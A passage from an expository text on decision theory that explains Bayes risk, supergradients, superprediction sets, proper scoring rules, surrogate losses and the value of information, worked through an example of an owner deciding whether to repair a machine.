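The usual statement of the theorem requires a differentiable function, but van Rooyen gives a short proof that also covers concave functions with corners. Setting n = 2m in the definition of a supergradient gives, by homogeneity, 2U⁺(m) ≤ U⁺(m) + m·v, so U⁺(m) ≤ m·v. Setting n = ½m gives ½U⁺(m) ≤ U⁺(m) − ½m·v, so m·v ≤ U⁺(m), and therefore U⁺(m) = m·v.

An action is therefore a Bayes act for m whenever its loss vector is a supergradient of U⁺ at m, because its total loss is then U⁺(m). At weights (0.2, 0.8), the supergradients include (2, 2) for repairing, (10, 0) for leaving, and every point on the segment between these two vectors. One such point is (6, 1), the loss vector of an owner who tosses a fair coin to decide.

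The slope of U contains less information than the gradient of U⁺. At p = 0.1 the slope is 10, which is the difference between the two losses from leaving the machine alone, but an action with losses (11, 1) would have the same slope. The gradient of U⁺ at the same belief is (10, 0), which gives both losses. For entropy, the derivative of the homogeneous extension with respect to m(θ) is −log(m(θ)/M), which is the loss of a forecaster who gave state θ the probability m(θ)/M. Differentiating −Σ p(θ) log p(θ) directly leaves an extra −1.

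Williamson uses Euler's theorem to simplify the divergence D(p,q), the extra expected loss from using the Bayes act for q when the belief is p. The general formula is U(q) + v_q·(p − q) − U(p), where v_q is the loss vector of the act for q. Euler's theorem gives U(q) = v_q·q and U(p) = v_p·p, so the formula reduces to p·(v_q − v_p). If the owner's belief is p = 0.5 but they act as if it were 0.1, they leave the machine alone when they should repair it. The loss vectors differ by (8, −2), so the extra expected loss is 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 = 3.

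Economists use the same mathematics to study costs. A firm that must produce a fixed output chooses the combination of labour, materials and other inputs that is cheapest at current prices. Its least cost is a concave, homogeneous function of the prices, and the function's slope with respect to each price gives the amount of that input the firm buys, a result known as Shephard's lemma. *The Geometry and Calculus of Losses* (Williamson and Cranko, 2023) traces the parallel in detail. Prices correspond to weights on states, and combinations of inputs correspond to loss vectors.

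### The Bayes risk as a support function

We can plot each of the owner's actions as a point, with the loss if the machine is faulty on the horizontal axis and the loss if it is sound on the vertical axis. Repairing is at (2, 2) and leaving is at (10, 0). For a given belief p, the points with expected loss c lie on the line px + (1 − p)y = c. The Bayes risk U(p) is the smallest c for which this line touches the set of available points. The line crosses the diagonal at (c, c), so we can read U(p) off the plot. At p = 0.2, the line passes through both actions and crosses the diagonal at (2, 2).

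This makes the Bayes risk a support function, apart from a change of sign. The usual support function of a set S takes the greatest value of m·x over the points x in S:

σ_S(m) = sup { m·x : x in S }

This is a convex function of m. The Bayes risk takes the least value instead of the greatest, so it is concave. The two are related by a double change of sign:

inf { m·x : x in S } = −σ_S(−m)

*Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* writes the Bayes risk with these two minus signs, while Williamson and Cranko define a separate "concave support function". Recording gains instead of losses would give the convex version directly.

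Many different sets have the same support function. As noted earlier, adding mixtures of the owner's actions does not change the least expected loss. Adding a point that is at least as bad as an available action in every state does not change it either. Machine learning researchers call the set of all such points, including the actions' own loss vectors, the superprediction set. From here on, S is the convex hull of the superprediction set together with its limit points. In the owner's case, S consists of the segment from (2, 2) to (10, 0) and everything above it or to its right.

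U⁺ also determines S, because a vector x belongs to S exactly when m·x ≥ U⁺(m) for all weights m. To see why, suppose x is outside S, so that some straight line separates x from S. Since S extends without limit upward and to the right, the line cannot slope upward, and it is therefore a line of equal expected loss for some non-negative weights m. S lies above this line and x below it, so m·x < U⁺(m). With more than two states, a plane replaces the line.

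Two decision problems with the same states therefore have the same Bayes risk exactly when they have the same S. *Proper-Composite Loss Functions in Arbitrary Dimensions* calls such problems "Bayes equivalent". If the number of actions is finite, every corner of S must be the loss vector of an actual action. For example, a problem with finitely many actions and Bayes risk min(2, 10p) must include actions with loss vectors (2, 2) and (10, 0). Any other actions must have loss vectors in S, but the Bayes risk does not determine how many of them there are.

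Operations on these sets correspond to operations on Bayes risks. Suppose the owner must also do the bystander's task of naming the machine's state. The owner can combine either choice about repairs with either answer, so the available loss vectors are all the sums of a vector from one problem and a vector from the other. The Bayes risk is then the sum of the two problems' Bayes risks, min(2, 10p) + min(p, 1 − p). Williamson uses this and more elaborate rules to build new loss functions from old ones.

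### Corners, edges and curves

Suppose a mechanic offers the owner a cheap patch, with a loss of 7 if the machine is faulty and 1.5 if it is sound. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in both states and better in one. Neither of the other actions dominates the patch, since repairing is worse if the machine is sound and leaving it alone is worse if it is faulty. Yet the patch is never a Bayes act. Its expected loss is 1.5 + 5.5p, which is more than the 2 for repairing whenever p is above 1/11 and more than the 10p for leaving the machine alone whenever p is below 1/3, so at least one of them is better at every belief. This is because, as the plot shows, tossing a fair coin between them gives expected losses of (6, 1), which are lower than the patch's (7, 1.5) in both states.

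Now suppose the mechanic offers an adjustment with losses (4, 1). The segment from (2, 2) to (10, 0) has a height of 1.5 above the point 4 on the horizontal axis, so the adjustment is below it and outside the old S. Its expected loss is 1 + 3p, and the Bayes risk becomes

U(p) = min(10p, 1 + 3p, 2)

The adjustment is a Bayes act when p is between 1/7 and 1/3. At p = 0.2 it lowers the Bayes risk from 2 to 1.6. (It also dominates the patch outright.)

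*Bayes with No Shame* proves that when there are finitely many states and all losses are finite, any option that no other option or mixture of options dominates is optimal for some belief. The proof takes a line or plane that touches the set at that option and uses the weights that define it as a prior. The converse, that an optimal option is undominated, requires a belief that gives every state positive probability. For example, an overhaul with losses (2, 5) would be a Bayes act for an owner certain of a fault, because its loss in that case equals the loss from repairing, even though repairing dominates it.

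Each corner of S corresponds to a straight piece of the graph of U, and each straight edge of S corresponds to a corner of the graph. S has a corner at (4, 1), where lines with a range of slopes can touch it, so adjusting the machine is optimal for a range of beliefs and U is straight over that range. The edge of S from (4, 1) to (10, 0) lies along a touching line at only one belief, p = 1/7. There the owner is indifferent between adjusting the machine and leaving it alone, and U has a corner. The slope of the edge gives the odds of a fault at that belief: the edge falls by 1 for every 6 units to the right, and the odds are 1 to 6. The edge from (2, 2) to (4, 1) falls by 1 for every 2 units, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or p = 1/3.

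A curved boundary arises when the best action changes continuously with the belief. Suppose a forecaster states a probability q that the machine is faulty and loses (1 − q)² if it is and q² if it is not. The expected loss is least at q = p, where it is p(1 − p). As q goes from 0 to 1, the loss vectors trace a smooth curve from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The homogeneous extension is U⁺(f, s) = fs/(f + s), and its gradient is (s²/(f + s)², f²/(f + s)²), which is the forecaster's loss vector for q = f/(f + s). Williamson and Cranko give a similar formula for any number of states, using the Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all states and so is twice the forecaster's loss when there are two states.

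Williamson notes that, in general, U⁺ is differentiable at m exactly when only one point of S has the least total loss there. If S has a flat edge, the points on that edge tie at one belief, so U⁺ is not differentiable there. A loss for stated probabilities is proper if reporting one's true belief minimizes expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. If S has a corner, the same loss vector is best for a range of beliefs. A forecaster who holds one of those beliefs could report any other in the range without penalty, so the loss is not strictly proper.

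Williamson and Cranko state that a loss is strictly proper if and only if S is strictly convex, meaning it has no flat edges, but this appears to mix up the two conditions. Suppose the forecaster loses the squared error plus 1 if the report is on the wrong side of one half. The honest report is still the only best one at every belief, so the loss is strictly proper. But its Bayes risk, p(1 − p) + min(p, 1 − p), has a corner at p = 0.5, so S has a flat edge. *Proper-Composite Loss Functions in Arbitrary Dimensions* handles this example correctly by requiring the Bayes risk to be strictly concave over beliefs, with no straight pieces. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) likewise identifies corners as the difference between proper and strictly proper losses, within the class of losses it studies.

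### Uses in machine learning

That class is the mixable losses, which matter when a learner repeatedly combines the predictions of several experts. If a loss is mixable, the learner can keep its total loss within a fixed amount of the best expert's, however many rounds they play. With two possible outcomes, *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* describes mixability as a condition on how sharply the boundary of the superprediction set curves. For some positive number η, one must be able to slide the curve

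e^(−ηx) + e^(−ηy) = 1

so that it touches any chosen point of the boundary while the whole set stays above it and to its right. With η = 1, this curve consists of the loss vectors (−log q, −log(1 − q)) of a forecaster with logarithmic loss. *The Geometry of Mixability* (2023) extends the idea to more outcomes. It shows that a proper loss is mixable when its superprediction set "slides freely" inside that of logarithmic loss, which means that one can move it, without turning it, to touch any point of the larger set's boundary from within.

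The owner's losses are not mixable, even if coin tosses are allowed. A curve that touched the middle of the edge from (2, 2) to (10, 0) would bend upward on both sides and leave the ends of the edge below it. *Constant Regret, Generalized Mixability, and Mirror Descent* shows that a mixable loss must have a differentiable Bayes risk, which agrees with this example because min(2, 10p) has a corner at p = 0.2. The paper also shows that every loss has a proper "support loss" with the same Bayes risk, whose loss vectors are supergradients of that risk, so it studies mixability using proper losses alone.

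Another use is in classification. A program that has to name a machine's state has the same loss vectors as the bystander, (0, 1) for answering "faulty" and (1, 0) for answering "sound". Training a program by minimizing its errors directly is often impractical, so engineers use a surrogate, a loss that is easier to minimize. With the hinge loss, the program outputs a number u, and its loss is max(0, 1 − u) if the machine is faulty and max(0, 1 + u) if it is sound. As u goes from −1 to 1, the loss vector moves in a straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Outputs outside this range increase one loss without reducing the other. The hinge loss therefore has the same S as the bystander's task with all losses doubled, and its Bayes risk is 2 min(p, 1 − p). For the logistic loss, another common surrogate, S has a curved boundary and the Bayes risk is Shannon's entropy.

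Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2022), in *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, developed this comparison into a general method. They call a surrogate polyhedral if it is convex and made of finitely many flat pieces, like the hinge loss. Its Bayes risk is then also made of flat pieces. A surrogate embeds a task with finitely many answers if each answer the task needs has a matching output that has the same losses and is optimal for the same beliefs. This is equivalent to the surrogate and the task having the same Bayes risk. Every task with finitely many answers has a polyhedral surrogate that embeds it, and every polyhedral surrogate embeds some such task. The method can therefore identify the problem that a badly chosen surrogate actually solves. They applied it to several surrogates for top-k classification, in which a program names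 k labels and succeeds if the right one is among them. Earlier work had shown that these surrogates could lead to wrong answers.

A matching Bayes risk is not enough, because the outputs must also be translated back into answers. Suppose a program trained with the hinge loss answers "faulty" only if its output u is at least 1. When a fault is more likely than not but not certain, the best output is exactly 1, which the rule translates correctly. But training may bring u ever closer to 1 from below, and the program would then answer "sound" every time even though its hinge loss was almost as low as possible. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that every polyhedral surrogate has a translation rule that avoids this problem, and show how to construct one.

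Van Rooyen's 2025 paper, *On Experiments*, uses the same geometry to make losses easier to minimize. Its "canonical loss" makes every supergradient of U⁺ available as a loss vector. This may give the decision maker new options, but it leaves the Bayes risk unchanged. Each loss vector splits into its average over the states and its differences from that average, which sum to zero. Two of these vectors with the same differences must have the same average, because otherwise the one with the higher average would be worse in every state and could not be optimal. The average is therefore a function Ψ of the differences, and van Rooyen proves that Ψ is convex.

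In the owner's original problem, where the only actions are repairing the machine and leaving it, a single number t describes the differences. The loss is Ψ(t) + t if the machine is faulty and Ψ(t) − t if it is sound. Repairing corresponds to t = 0 with an average loss of 2, and leaving to t = 5 with an average loss of 5. Between them, Ψ(t) = 2 + 0.6t. Below t = 0 it is 2 − t, and above t = 5 it is t, so its slope increases from −1 to 0.6 to 1. The expected loss is Ψ(t) + (2p − 1)t, which is convex in t, so a method that moves downhill will find the minimum. The minimum is at t = 0 when p is above 0.2 and at t = 5 when p is below 0.2. Searching along this line therefore gives the same answers and the same Bayes risk as choosing between the two actions.

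## Recovering a decision problem from a concave function

A Bayes risk U determines S, the set of loss vectors whose expected loss is at least U at every belief. The same definition applies to any function U of the belief, even one that did not come from a decision problem. DeGroot showed that if U is continuous and concave, the decision problem whose actions are the vectors in S has Bayes risk U.

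Suppose there are finitely many states, and let U be continuous and concave. Let the actions be all lists of numbers v, one for each state, such that Σ p(θ)v(θ) ≥ U(p) for every belief p. Action v has loss v(θ) in state θ, so its expected loss is a linear function of the belief that lies on or above U. The Bayes risk of this problem is therefore at least U(p).

To show that the Bayes risk is no higher than U(p), let c be any number greater than U(p). The region on and under the graph of U is convex because U is concave, and it contains its boundary because U is continuous. The point (p, c) is outside this region, so some flat surface separates the two. This surface cannot be vertical, because the region contains the point (p, U(p)) directly below (p, c). It is therefore the graph of a linear function that lies above U everywhere and is less than c at p. That function is one of the actions,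 so the Bayes risk at p is less than c. Since c can be as close to U(p) as we like, the Bayes risk is U(p).

If U(p) = min(2, 10p), the actions include the owner's two original options and many that nobody would choose, such as (12, 5).

Together, the converse and DeGroot's theorem on information imply that if no experiment raises a continuous measure of uncertainty on average, that measure is the Bayes risk of some decision problem. The problem may not be one that anyone faces, because its actions are only lists of numbers, and a measure chosen for mathematical convenience may correspond to losses that no real choice would bring.

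### Reported probabilities as actions

DeGroot's construction uses far more actions than it needs. One linear function that touches U at each belief is usually enough, and we can label it by the belief q where it touches. The decision maker's action is then to report a probability q. With two states, and writing U′(q) for the slope of U at q, the losses are

Loss if faulty: U(q) + (1 − q)U′(q)

Loss if sound: U(q) − qU′(q)

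These losses are the heights, at p = 1 and p = 0, of the tangent line to U at q. Someone with belief p who reports q has an expected loss of U(q) + (p − q)U′(q), which is the height of the same line at p. The line lies on or above U and touches it at q, so reporting q = p is a Bayes act and the Bayes risk is U(p). The loss is therefore a proper scoring rule. If U has a corner at q, any line that touches U there without crossing it can replace the tangent.

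With more states, a supergradient h of U at q replaces the slope, and the loss in state θ is

L(θ,q) = U(q) + h(θ) − Σ q(j)h(j)

where the sum is over all states j. If h is a supergradient of the homogeneous extension U⁺, Euler's theorem gives U(q) = Σ q(j)h(j), and the loss is simply h(θ).

The formula gives the logarithmic loss when applied to Shannon's entropy. The derivative of the entropy's homogeneous extension, given earlier, is −log(m(θ)/M), where M is the total weight. At a belief q, this equals −log q(θ). In the machine example, a forecaster who reports a 0.2 probability of a fault loses 1.61 if the machine is faulty and 0.22 if it is sound. If the forecaster's true belief is 0.5, the expected loss from this report is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for an honest report.

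Every proper scoring rule with finite expected losses for honest reports arises in this way. Its Bayes risk is concave, and its loss vectors are supergradients of that risk because they belong to Bayes acts.

In 1956, John McCarthy stated this characterization for finitely many outcomes, without proof, using a homogeneous function and its gradient. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with the first clear statement of what makes a scoring rule proper. In 1971, Leonard Savage described proper scoring rules for finitely many outcomes through supporting lines and planes, and used the rules as a foundation for subjective probability. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to prove McCarthy's theorem and extend it to forecasts given as probability densities.

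Gneiting and Raftery proved the characterization for general outcome spaces in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007). They also made Savage's version rigorous by specifying where a score may be infinite. They treat scores as rewards, so they work with convex functions instead of the concave Bayes risk.

An ordinary decision problem can also be turned directly into a proper scoring rule. In *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, Dawid and Musio (2014) choose a Bayes act for each belief and let the loss from reporting q be the loss from the Bayes act for q. A false report leads to an act chosen for a different belief, and under the reporter's actual belief that act cannot have a lower expected loss than the Bayes act. For example, suppose the owner tells a mechanic only the probability of a fault, and the mechanic repairs the machine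 if that probability is at least 0.2. The owner has no reason to lie, but reporting 0.6 instead of 0.5 would lead to the same repair and the same expected loss, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

Bon, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive Privacy*, apply this to the release of sensitive data. They imagine an adversary who sees a published statistic, updates their belief about the data and takes the action that is worst for privacy under that belief. Suppose the adversary names an interval of fixed length, and privacy is 1 if the true figure lies outside it and 0 if it lies inside. The adversary picks the interval with the greatest probability. The resulting privacy, as a function of the adversary's belief and the true figure, is a proper scoring rule.

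With two states, one can also build a concave function from many repair decisions. Suppose in one of them missing a fault brings a loss of 1 − c, repairing a sound machine brings a loss of c, and the right choice brings no loss. If p is the probability of a fault, the Bayes risk is min((1 − c)p, c(1 − p)), which has a corner at the threshold p = c. A theorem by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, represents proper scoring rules for two states as weighted combinations of such problems. If U is smooth and is zero at certainty, the weight on threshold c is −U″(c), the rate at which the slope of U falls there.

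For a forecaster whose loss is the squared error, U(p) = p(1 − p) and the weight is 2 at every threshold. This forecaster has the same Bayes risk as someone who will be told a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then make the corresponding repair decision with losses doubled. For entropy, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

### Six losses and their Bayes risks

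The state can be anything in the first three rows of the table, but in the last three it is a number, such as the hours a repair will take. The level τ in the last row is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

| Loss | Amount lost | Bayes act | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −log q(θ) | Report q = p | Shannon entropy, −Σ p(θ) log p(θ) |
| Brier score | (1 − q(θ))² plus the sum of q(j)² over the other states j | Report q = p | 1 − Σ p(θ)² |
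| Zero-one | 0 for naming the true state, 1 otherwise | Name a most probable state | 1 − the largest p(θ) |
| Squared error | (θ − a)² | State the mean | Variance |
| Absolute error | The distance between a and θ | State a median | Mean distance from the median |
| Quantile loss at level τ | τ(θ − a) if θ is above a, (1 − τ)(a − θ) if it is below | State a τ-quantile | τ(1 − τ) × (mean above the quantile − mean below it) |

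A τ-quantile is a value that the state falls below with probability τ, so a median is a 0.5-quantile. The formula for the last Bayes risk assumes a continuous distribution. Grünwald and Dawid work out the Bayes risks for the logarithmic, Brier, zero-one and squared-error losses.

To derive the Brier entry, consider one state j. It adds (1 − q(j))² to the loss if it is the true state, which has probability p(j), and q(j)² otherwise. Its expected contribution is

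p(j)(1 − q(j))² + (1 − p(j))q(j)² = p(j) − 2p(j)q(j) + q(j)²

Since the probabilities p(j) add up to one, summing over the states gives

1 − 2Σ p(j)q(j) + Σ q(j)² = 1 − Σ p(j)² + Σ (p(j) − q(j))²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only Bayes act and the Bayes risk is 1 − Σ p(j)². The last term is also the divergence D(p,q), the extra expected loss from reporting q when the belief is p.

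The quantile entry follows from looking at a small change in a. Raising a by a small amount ε adds (1 − τ)ε to the loss if the state is below a and subtracts τε if it is above. If F is the probability that the state is below a, the expected change is

(1 − τ)εF − τε(1 − F) = ε(F − τ)

Raising a is therefore worthwhile while F is less than τ and harmful once F is greater, so the best a is a τ-quantile.

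At that value, the state is below a with probability τ and above it with probability 1 − τ. Let B be the mean of the states below a and A the mean of those above. The expected loss is τ(1 − τ)(A − a) + (1 − τ)τ(a − B), which simplifies to τ(1 − τ)(A − B).

Suppose a repair will take between 0 and 10 hours, with every duration equally likely. The owner books a mechanic in advance and loses 4 for each hour too few and 1 for each hour too many. This loss is five times the quantile loss with τ = 0.8, so the owner should book 8 hours. Repairs that take longer than 8 hours average 9 hours, and the rest average 4. The Bayes risk is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (9 − 4) = 4.

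### Infinite slopes and missing minima

DeGroot's construction returns U as an infimum, which may not be attained. At any belief that gives every state positive probability, a finite concave function has a finite supergradient, so a Bayes act exists. If some state has probability zero, there may be no finite supergradient and therefore no Bayes act.

The graph of entropy becomes vertical as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the machine is sound but can only report probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Reporting q has an expected loss of −log(1 − q), which approaches zero as q falls but never reaches it. The entropy at certainty is zero, so no available report is a Bayes act.

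Allowing the report q = 0 fixes this. Its loss is zero if the machine is sound and infinite if it is faulty, so its expected loss at p = 0 is zero under the usual convention that zero times infinity is zero. Gneiting and Raftery permit an infinite score only in states to which the report gives probability zero. Frongillo and Kash (2012) say in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* that the logarithmic loss is almost the only reason their general theory allows infinite values.

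Someone who thinks that no real loss is infinite can cap the logarithmic loss at 6.9 by limiting reports to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. The Bayes risk still equals the entropy for beliefs in that range, and at certainty it is 0.001 instead of zero.

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) state that a function is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem exactly when it is concave and equals zero whenever the outcome is certain. They require a Bayes act at every belief, so an infimum that no action attains is not enough. In *On Concave Functions over Lotteries*, Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine (2023) presented a counterexample to this theorem, using a concave function on three outcomes to show that the minimum can fail to exist.

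In terms of the machine, let a be the probability that only the motor is faulty, b the probability that only the pump is, and 1 − a − b the probability that the machine is sound. Plot a and b on two axes and draw a circle that touches both. The function is 0 at the origin, where the machine is certainly sound, and −1 on the outer arc of the circle. Along each straight line from the origin, it changes in proportion to the distance. If r is the circle's radius, a little algebra gives

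V(a,b) = (√(2ab) − a − b)/r

The circle is tangent to each axis where it touches, which makes the slope of V infinite there.

V is not zero when the motor is certainly faulty, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Adding the linear function (a + b)/r corrects this without creating or removing any Bayes acts, and leaves √(2ab)/r. Apart from a constant factor, the counterexample is therefore

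U(a,b) = √(ab)

A simple decision problem has this Bayes risk. Suppose the owner chooses a positive number t and loses t/2 if the motor is faulty, 1/(2t) if the pump is faulty, and nothing if the machine is sound. The expected loss is (ta + b/t)/2. When a and b are both positive, it is smallest at t = √(b/a), where it equals √(ab). But if a is positive and b is zero, the expected loss is ta/2, which the owner can always reduce by choosing a smaller t, so no choice attains the Bayes risk of zero.

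Infinite losses also solve this problem. We can add one action whose loss is infinite if the pump is faulty and zero otherwise, and another whose loss is infinite if the motor is faulty and zero otherwise. The first has zero expected loss when b = 0, and the second when a = 0, so each is a Bayes act there. Neither action changes the Bayes risk at other beliefs.

According to *measuring information and uncertainty1*, a summary of Frankel and Kamenica's paper, they allow a utility of minus infinity, provided that at least one action has finite utility in every state. The choice t = 1 meets that condition. Corrao and colleagues consider only actions whose utilities are finite and continuous.

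The same repair works for every finite concave function when the number of states is finite. A belief p is not at an edge of the set of beliefs confined to the states it gives positive probability, so some finite linear function equals U at p and is at least U throughout that set. The action for p takes its losses in those states from this function and has infinite loss in the others. This action is a Bayes act for p, and its expected loss is at least U at every other belief. Gneiting and Raftery reach the same conclusion, noting that every bounded convex function generates a proper scoring rule.

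The counterexample therefore does not refute Frankel and Kamenica's theorem for finitely many states if losses can be infinite. If all losses had to be finite, the theorem would fail, but entropy on two states would already show this without a third outcome. Corrao and colleagues also use their example against a theorem Machina published in 1984. That objection holds, because Machina's actions are continuous functions with finite values.

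If losses can be infinite, U need not even be continuous. Let U be 1 when there is any doubt about the machine's state and 0 when there is none. This function is concave but jumps at certainty. With finite losses, any linear function that is at least 1 at every uncertain belief must also be at least 1 at the certain ones, so DeGroot's construction returns 1 everywhere. We can recover U by letting the owner either decline to name the state and lose 1, or name it and lose nothing if right and an infinite amount if wrong.

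### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, a concave function may not be the Bayes risk of any decision problem, even if losses can be infinite. Suppose again that a repair will take between 0 and 10 hours, and let U be the total probability that a belief places on individual exact durations. U is 1 for someone certain that the repair will take exactly 3 hours, and 0 for someone who thinks all durations are equally likely. It is linear, and therefore concave. If U were a Bayes risk, every action's expected loss would be at least U for every belief. Every action would then have a loss of at least 1 at each exact duration, and so an expected loss of at least 1 when all durations are equally likely. The Bayes risk for that belief would be at least 1, but U is 0.

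Corrao and colleagues give a condition that rules out such functions. Suppose the possible states form a compact set, such as the durations from 0 to 10 hours, inclusive. They prove that a function U is an infimum of expected losses, with each action's loss finite and continuous in the state, exactly when U is concave and upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that if a sequence of beliefs converges to p, the values of U along the sequence cannot approach a limit greater than U(p). Beliefs converge to p when the expected value of every continuous function converges to its expected value under p.

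The function in the example fails this test. Consider a sequence of beliefs that assign equal probabilities to 10 evenly spaced durations, then 100, then 1,000, and so on. The sequence converges to the belief that all durations are equally likely. U equals 1 for every belief in the sequence but 0 for the limit.

This result still guarantees only an infimum. To guarantee a minimum, Gneiting and Raftery's general theorem requires a supergradient at every belief, and with infinitely many states its existence must be assumed separately. The expected losses must also be well defined and the Bayes risk finite, which may mean excluding some beliefs. For example, squared error requires beliefs with finite variance.

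The continuous ranked probability score, a common loss for forecasts of numbers, needs only a finite mean. The forecaster reports a distribution, which gives a probability that the repair will take at most x hours for each x. The loss adds up the squared errors of these probabilities over all values of x. Waghmare and Ziegel give its Bayes risk as the integral of F(x)(1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the probability of at most x hours. For someone who thinks all durations up to 10 hours are equally likely, this is 10/6, or about 1.67.

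Excluding some beliefs does not necessarily make new scoring rules possible. If a forecaster's belief is known to be a normal distribution, for example, a rule only needs to encourage honesty among normal distributions. This set of beliefs is not convex, because mixtures of normal distributions are usually not normal. Frongillo and Kash prove that any rule that is proper for a non-convex set of beliefs extends to one that is also proper for all their mixtures.

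### Losses in units of utility

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty in someone who minimizes expected loss. Most people do not minimize expected loss when the losses are money, because they are risk-averse. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an investor who pays an analyst to report a probability r that a project will succeed. The payment is 100[1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails.

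Suppose the analyst thinks success has probability 0.75. Reporting 0.75 yields 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. Reporting 0.5 yields 75 in either case. An analyst who cares only about the average reports 0.75 truthfully, but one who is averse enough to risk prefers the certain 75.

For example, suppose the analyst's utility from an amount of money z is −e^(−0.025z), which flattens as z increases. The analyst then values the honest report the same as a certain payment of about 74.4, slightly less than the 75 for reporting 0.5. The payment for reporting r falls short of 100 by 100(r − x)², and the least expected shortfall is 100p(1 − p). This is the Bayes risk of an analyst who is indifferent to risk, but not of this one.

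Liu and Saona show how to correct the rule when the analyst has this kind of utility. A rule with payments s is proper exactly when the amounts e^(−0.025s), treated as losses, come from the supergradients of a positive concave function. One can therefore convert a proper scoring rule for these losses into money. For example, if the loss is 0.082 + 0.918(r − x)², the payment is the amount s for which e^(−0.025s) equals that loss. The payments still range from 0 to 100. An honest report of 0.75 now pays 78.8 after a success and 20.5 after a failure, which is worth as much to the analyst as a certain 54.8, while a report of 0.5 pays only 46.6 either way.

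This correction requires the investor to know how risk-averse the analyst is. Liu and Saona also identify the rules that are proper for every degree of risk aversion in their two-state model. Except when the analyst reports complete certainty, which allows slightly more freedom, such a rule either makes the payment independent of the report or pays a fixed higher amount if the state reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount if it does not. These rules reveal at most which state the analyst thinks more likely, as in the bystander's task of naming the machine's state.

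The investor can learn the exact probability without knowing the analyst's utility by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. If the chance of winning is 1 − (r − x)², an analyst with belief 0.75 wins with probability 0.8125 by reporting honestly and 0.75 by reporting 0.5. The analyst either wins the prize or doesn't, so the honest report is better for anyone who wants the prize and maximizes expected utility, however risk-averse they are.

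## Separating uncertainty from unavoidable loss

An owner who is certain that the machine is faulty still has a Bayes risk of 2, because the repair costs 2. No test could save that money. To measure uncertainty alone, we have to subtract the loss that would remain even if the owner knew the machine's state.

Some losses depend only on the state. Suppose a faulty machine has already spoiled goods worth 3. Repairing a faulty machine then has a loss of 5, and leaving it alone has a loss of 13. The losses for a sound machine are unchanged. The expected loss of each action rises by 3p, so the Bayes act does not change at any belief, and the Bayes risk becomes min(2, 10p) + 3p. In general, adding k(θ) to every loss in state θ adds Σ p(θ)k(θ), a linear function of the belief, to U.

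A cost of this kind does not affect the information in an experiment either. An experiment leaves the expected value of a linear function unchanged, so the extra term cancels out of U(p) − E[U(p_X)].

We can therefore subtract the smallest loss available in each state from every loss in that state. The smallest loss is 2 for a faulty machine and 0 for a sound one.

| Action | Avoidable loss if faulty | Avoidable loss if sound |
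|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0 | 2 |
| Leave | 8 | 0 |

The Bayes risk of this reduced problem is the cost of uncertainty:

C(p) = U(p) − Σ p(θ) minₐ L(θ,a) = min(2, 10p) − 2p = min(2 − 2p, 8p)

C is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and reaches its highest value, 1.6, at p = 0.2. U has the same value at every belief from 0.2 to 1, so the subtraction also changes which beliefs count as the most uncertain. C is also the expected value of perfect information, so an owner at p = 0.2 should pay at most 1.6 for a test that never errs. At this belief, the test that detects 90% of faults and gives a false alarm on 20% of sound machines lowers U from 2 to 0.88 on average and C from 1.6 to 0.48, so its information is 1.12 by either measure.

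A change in the losses can affect U and C very differently. If the price of a repair rises from 2 to 9, an owner at p = 0.2 leaves the machine alone, and U stays at 2. But C falls from 1.6 to 0.2, because an owner who knew of a fault could now save only 1 by repairing it.

### The value of a single result

As in earlier examples, a single result can raise the Bayes risk. For an owner who starts at p = 0.1, a positive result from the same test raises the fault probability to one third and the Bayes risk from 1 to 2, so the result seems to have left the owner worse off.

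The owner is still better off for having seen the result. Without it, the owner would have left the machine alone, which has an expected loss of 3.33 at a fault probability of one third. A repair has a loss of 2, so seeing the result reduces the expected loss by 1.33. This reduction is the divergence D(posterior, prior), the extra expected loss from keeping to the Bayes act for the prior.

| Result | Probability | Fault probability after it | Fall in U | Fall in C | Value of the news |
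|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.27 | 0.333 | −1 | −0.53 | 1.33 |
| Negative | 0.73 | 0.014 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A negative result makes the owner much more confident but is worth nothing by this measure, because the owner would have left the machine alone anyway. Similar changes of belief can also differ greatly in value. Moving from 0.19 to 0.5 is worth 3 to the owner, while moving from 0.21 to 0.5 is worth nothing.

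All three averages agree because the columns differ only by multiples of the change in the fault probability, and that change averages zero. The fall in C is the fall in U plus 2 times the change, and the value of the news is the fall in U plus 10 times the change, where 10 is the slope of U at the prior. The value of the news, in the last column, has the further advantage that it is unaffected by a cost that depends only on the state, whereas such a cost alters the fall in the Bayes risk after a particular result.

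In 1984, DeGroot considered defining the information in a single observation as the fall in uncertainty, but rejected this because the fall can be negative. He argued that people should not regret or discard an observation that leaves them less certain, since they learn from it that their prior was probably concentrated around the wrong value. His corrected definition, given in the last column, is what Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had already called the conditional value of sample information.

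Geometrically, the value of the news is the gap at the posterior between the graph of U and its tangent at the prior. The gap is never negative because U is concave. Since the tangent is linear, its average height over the possible posteriors is U(prior).

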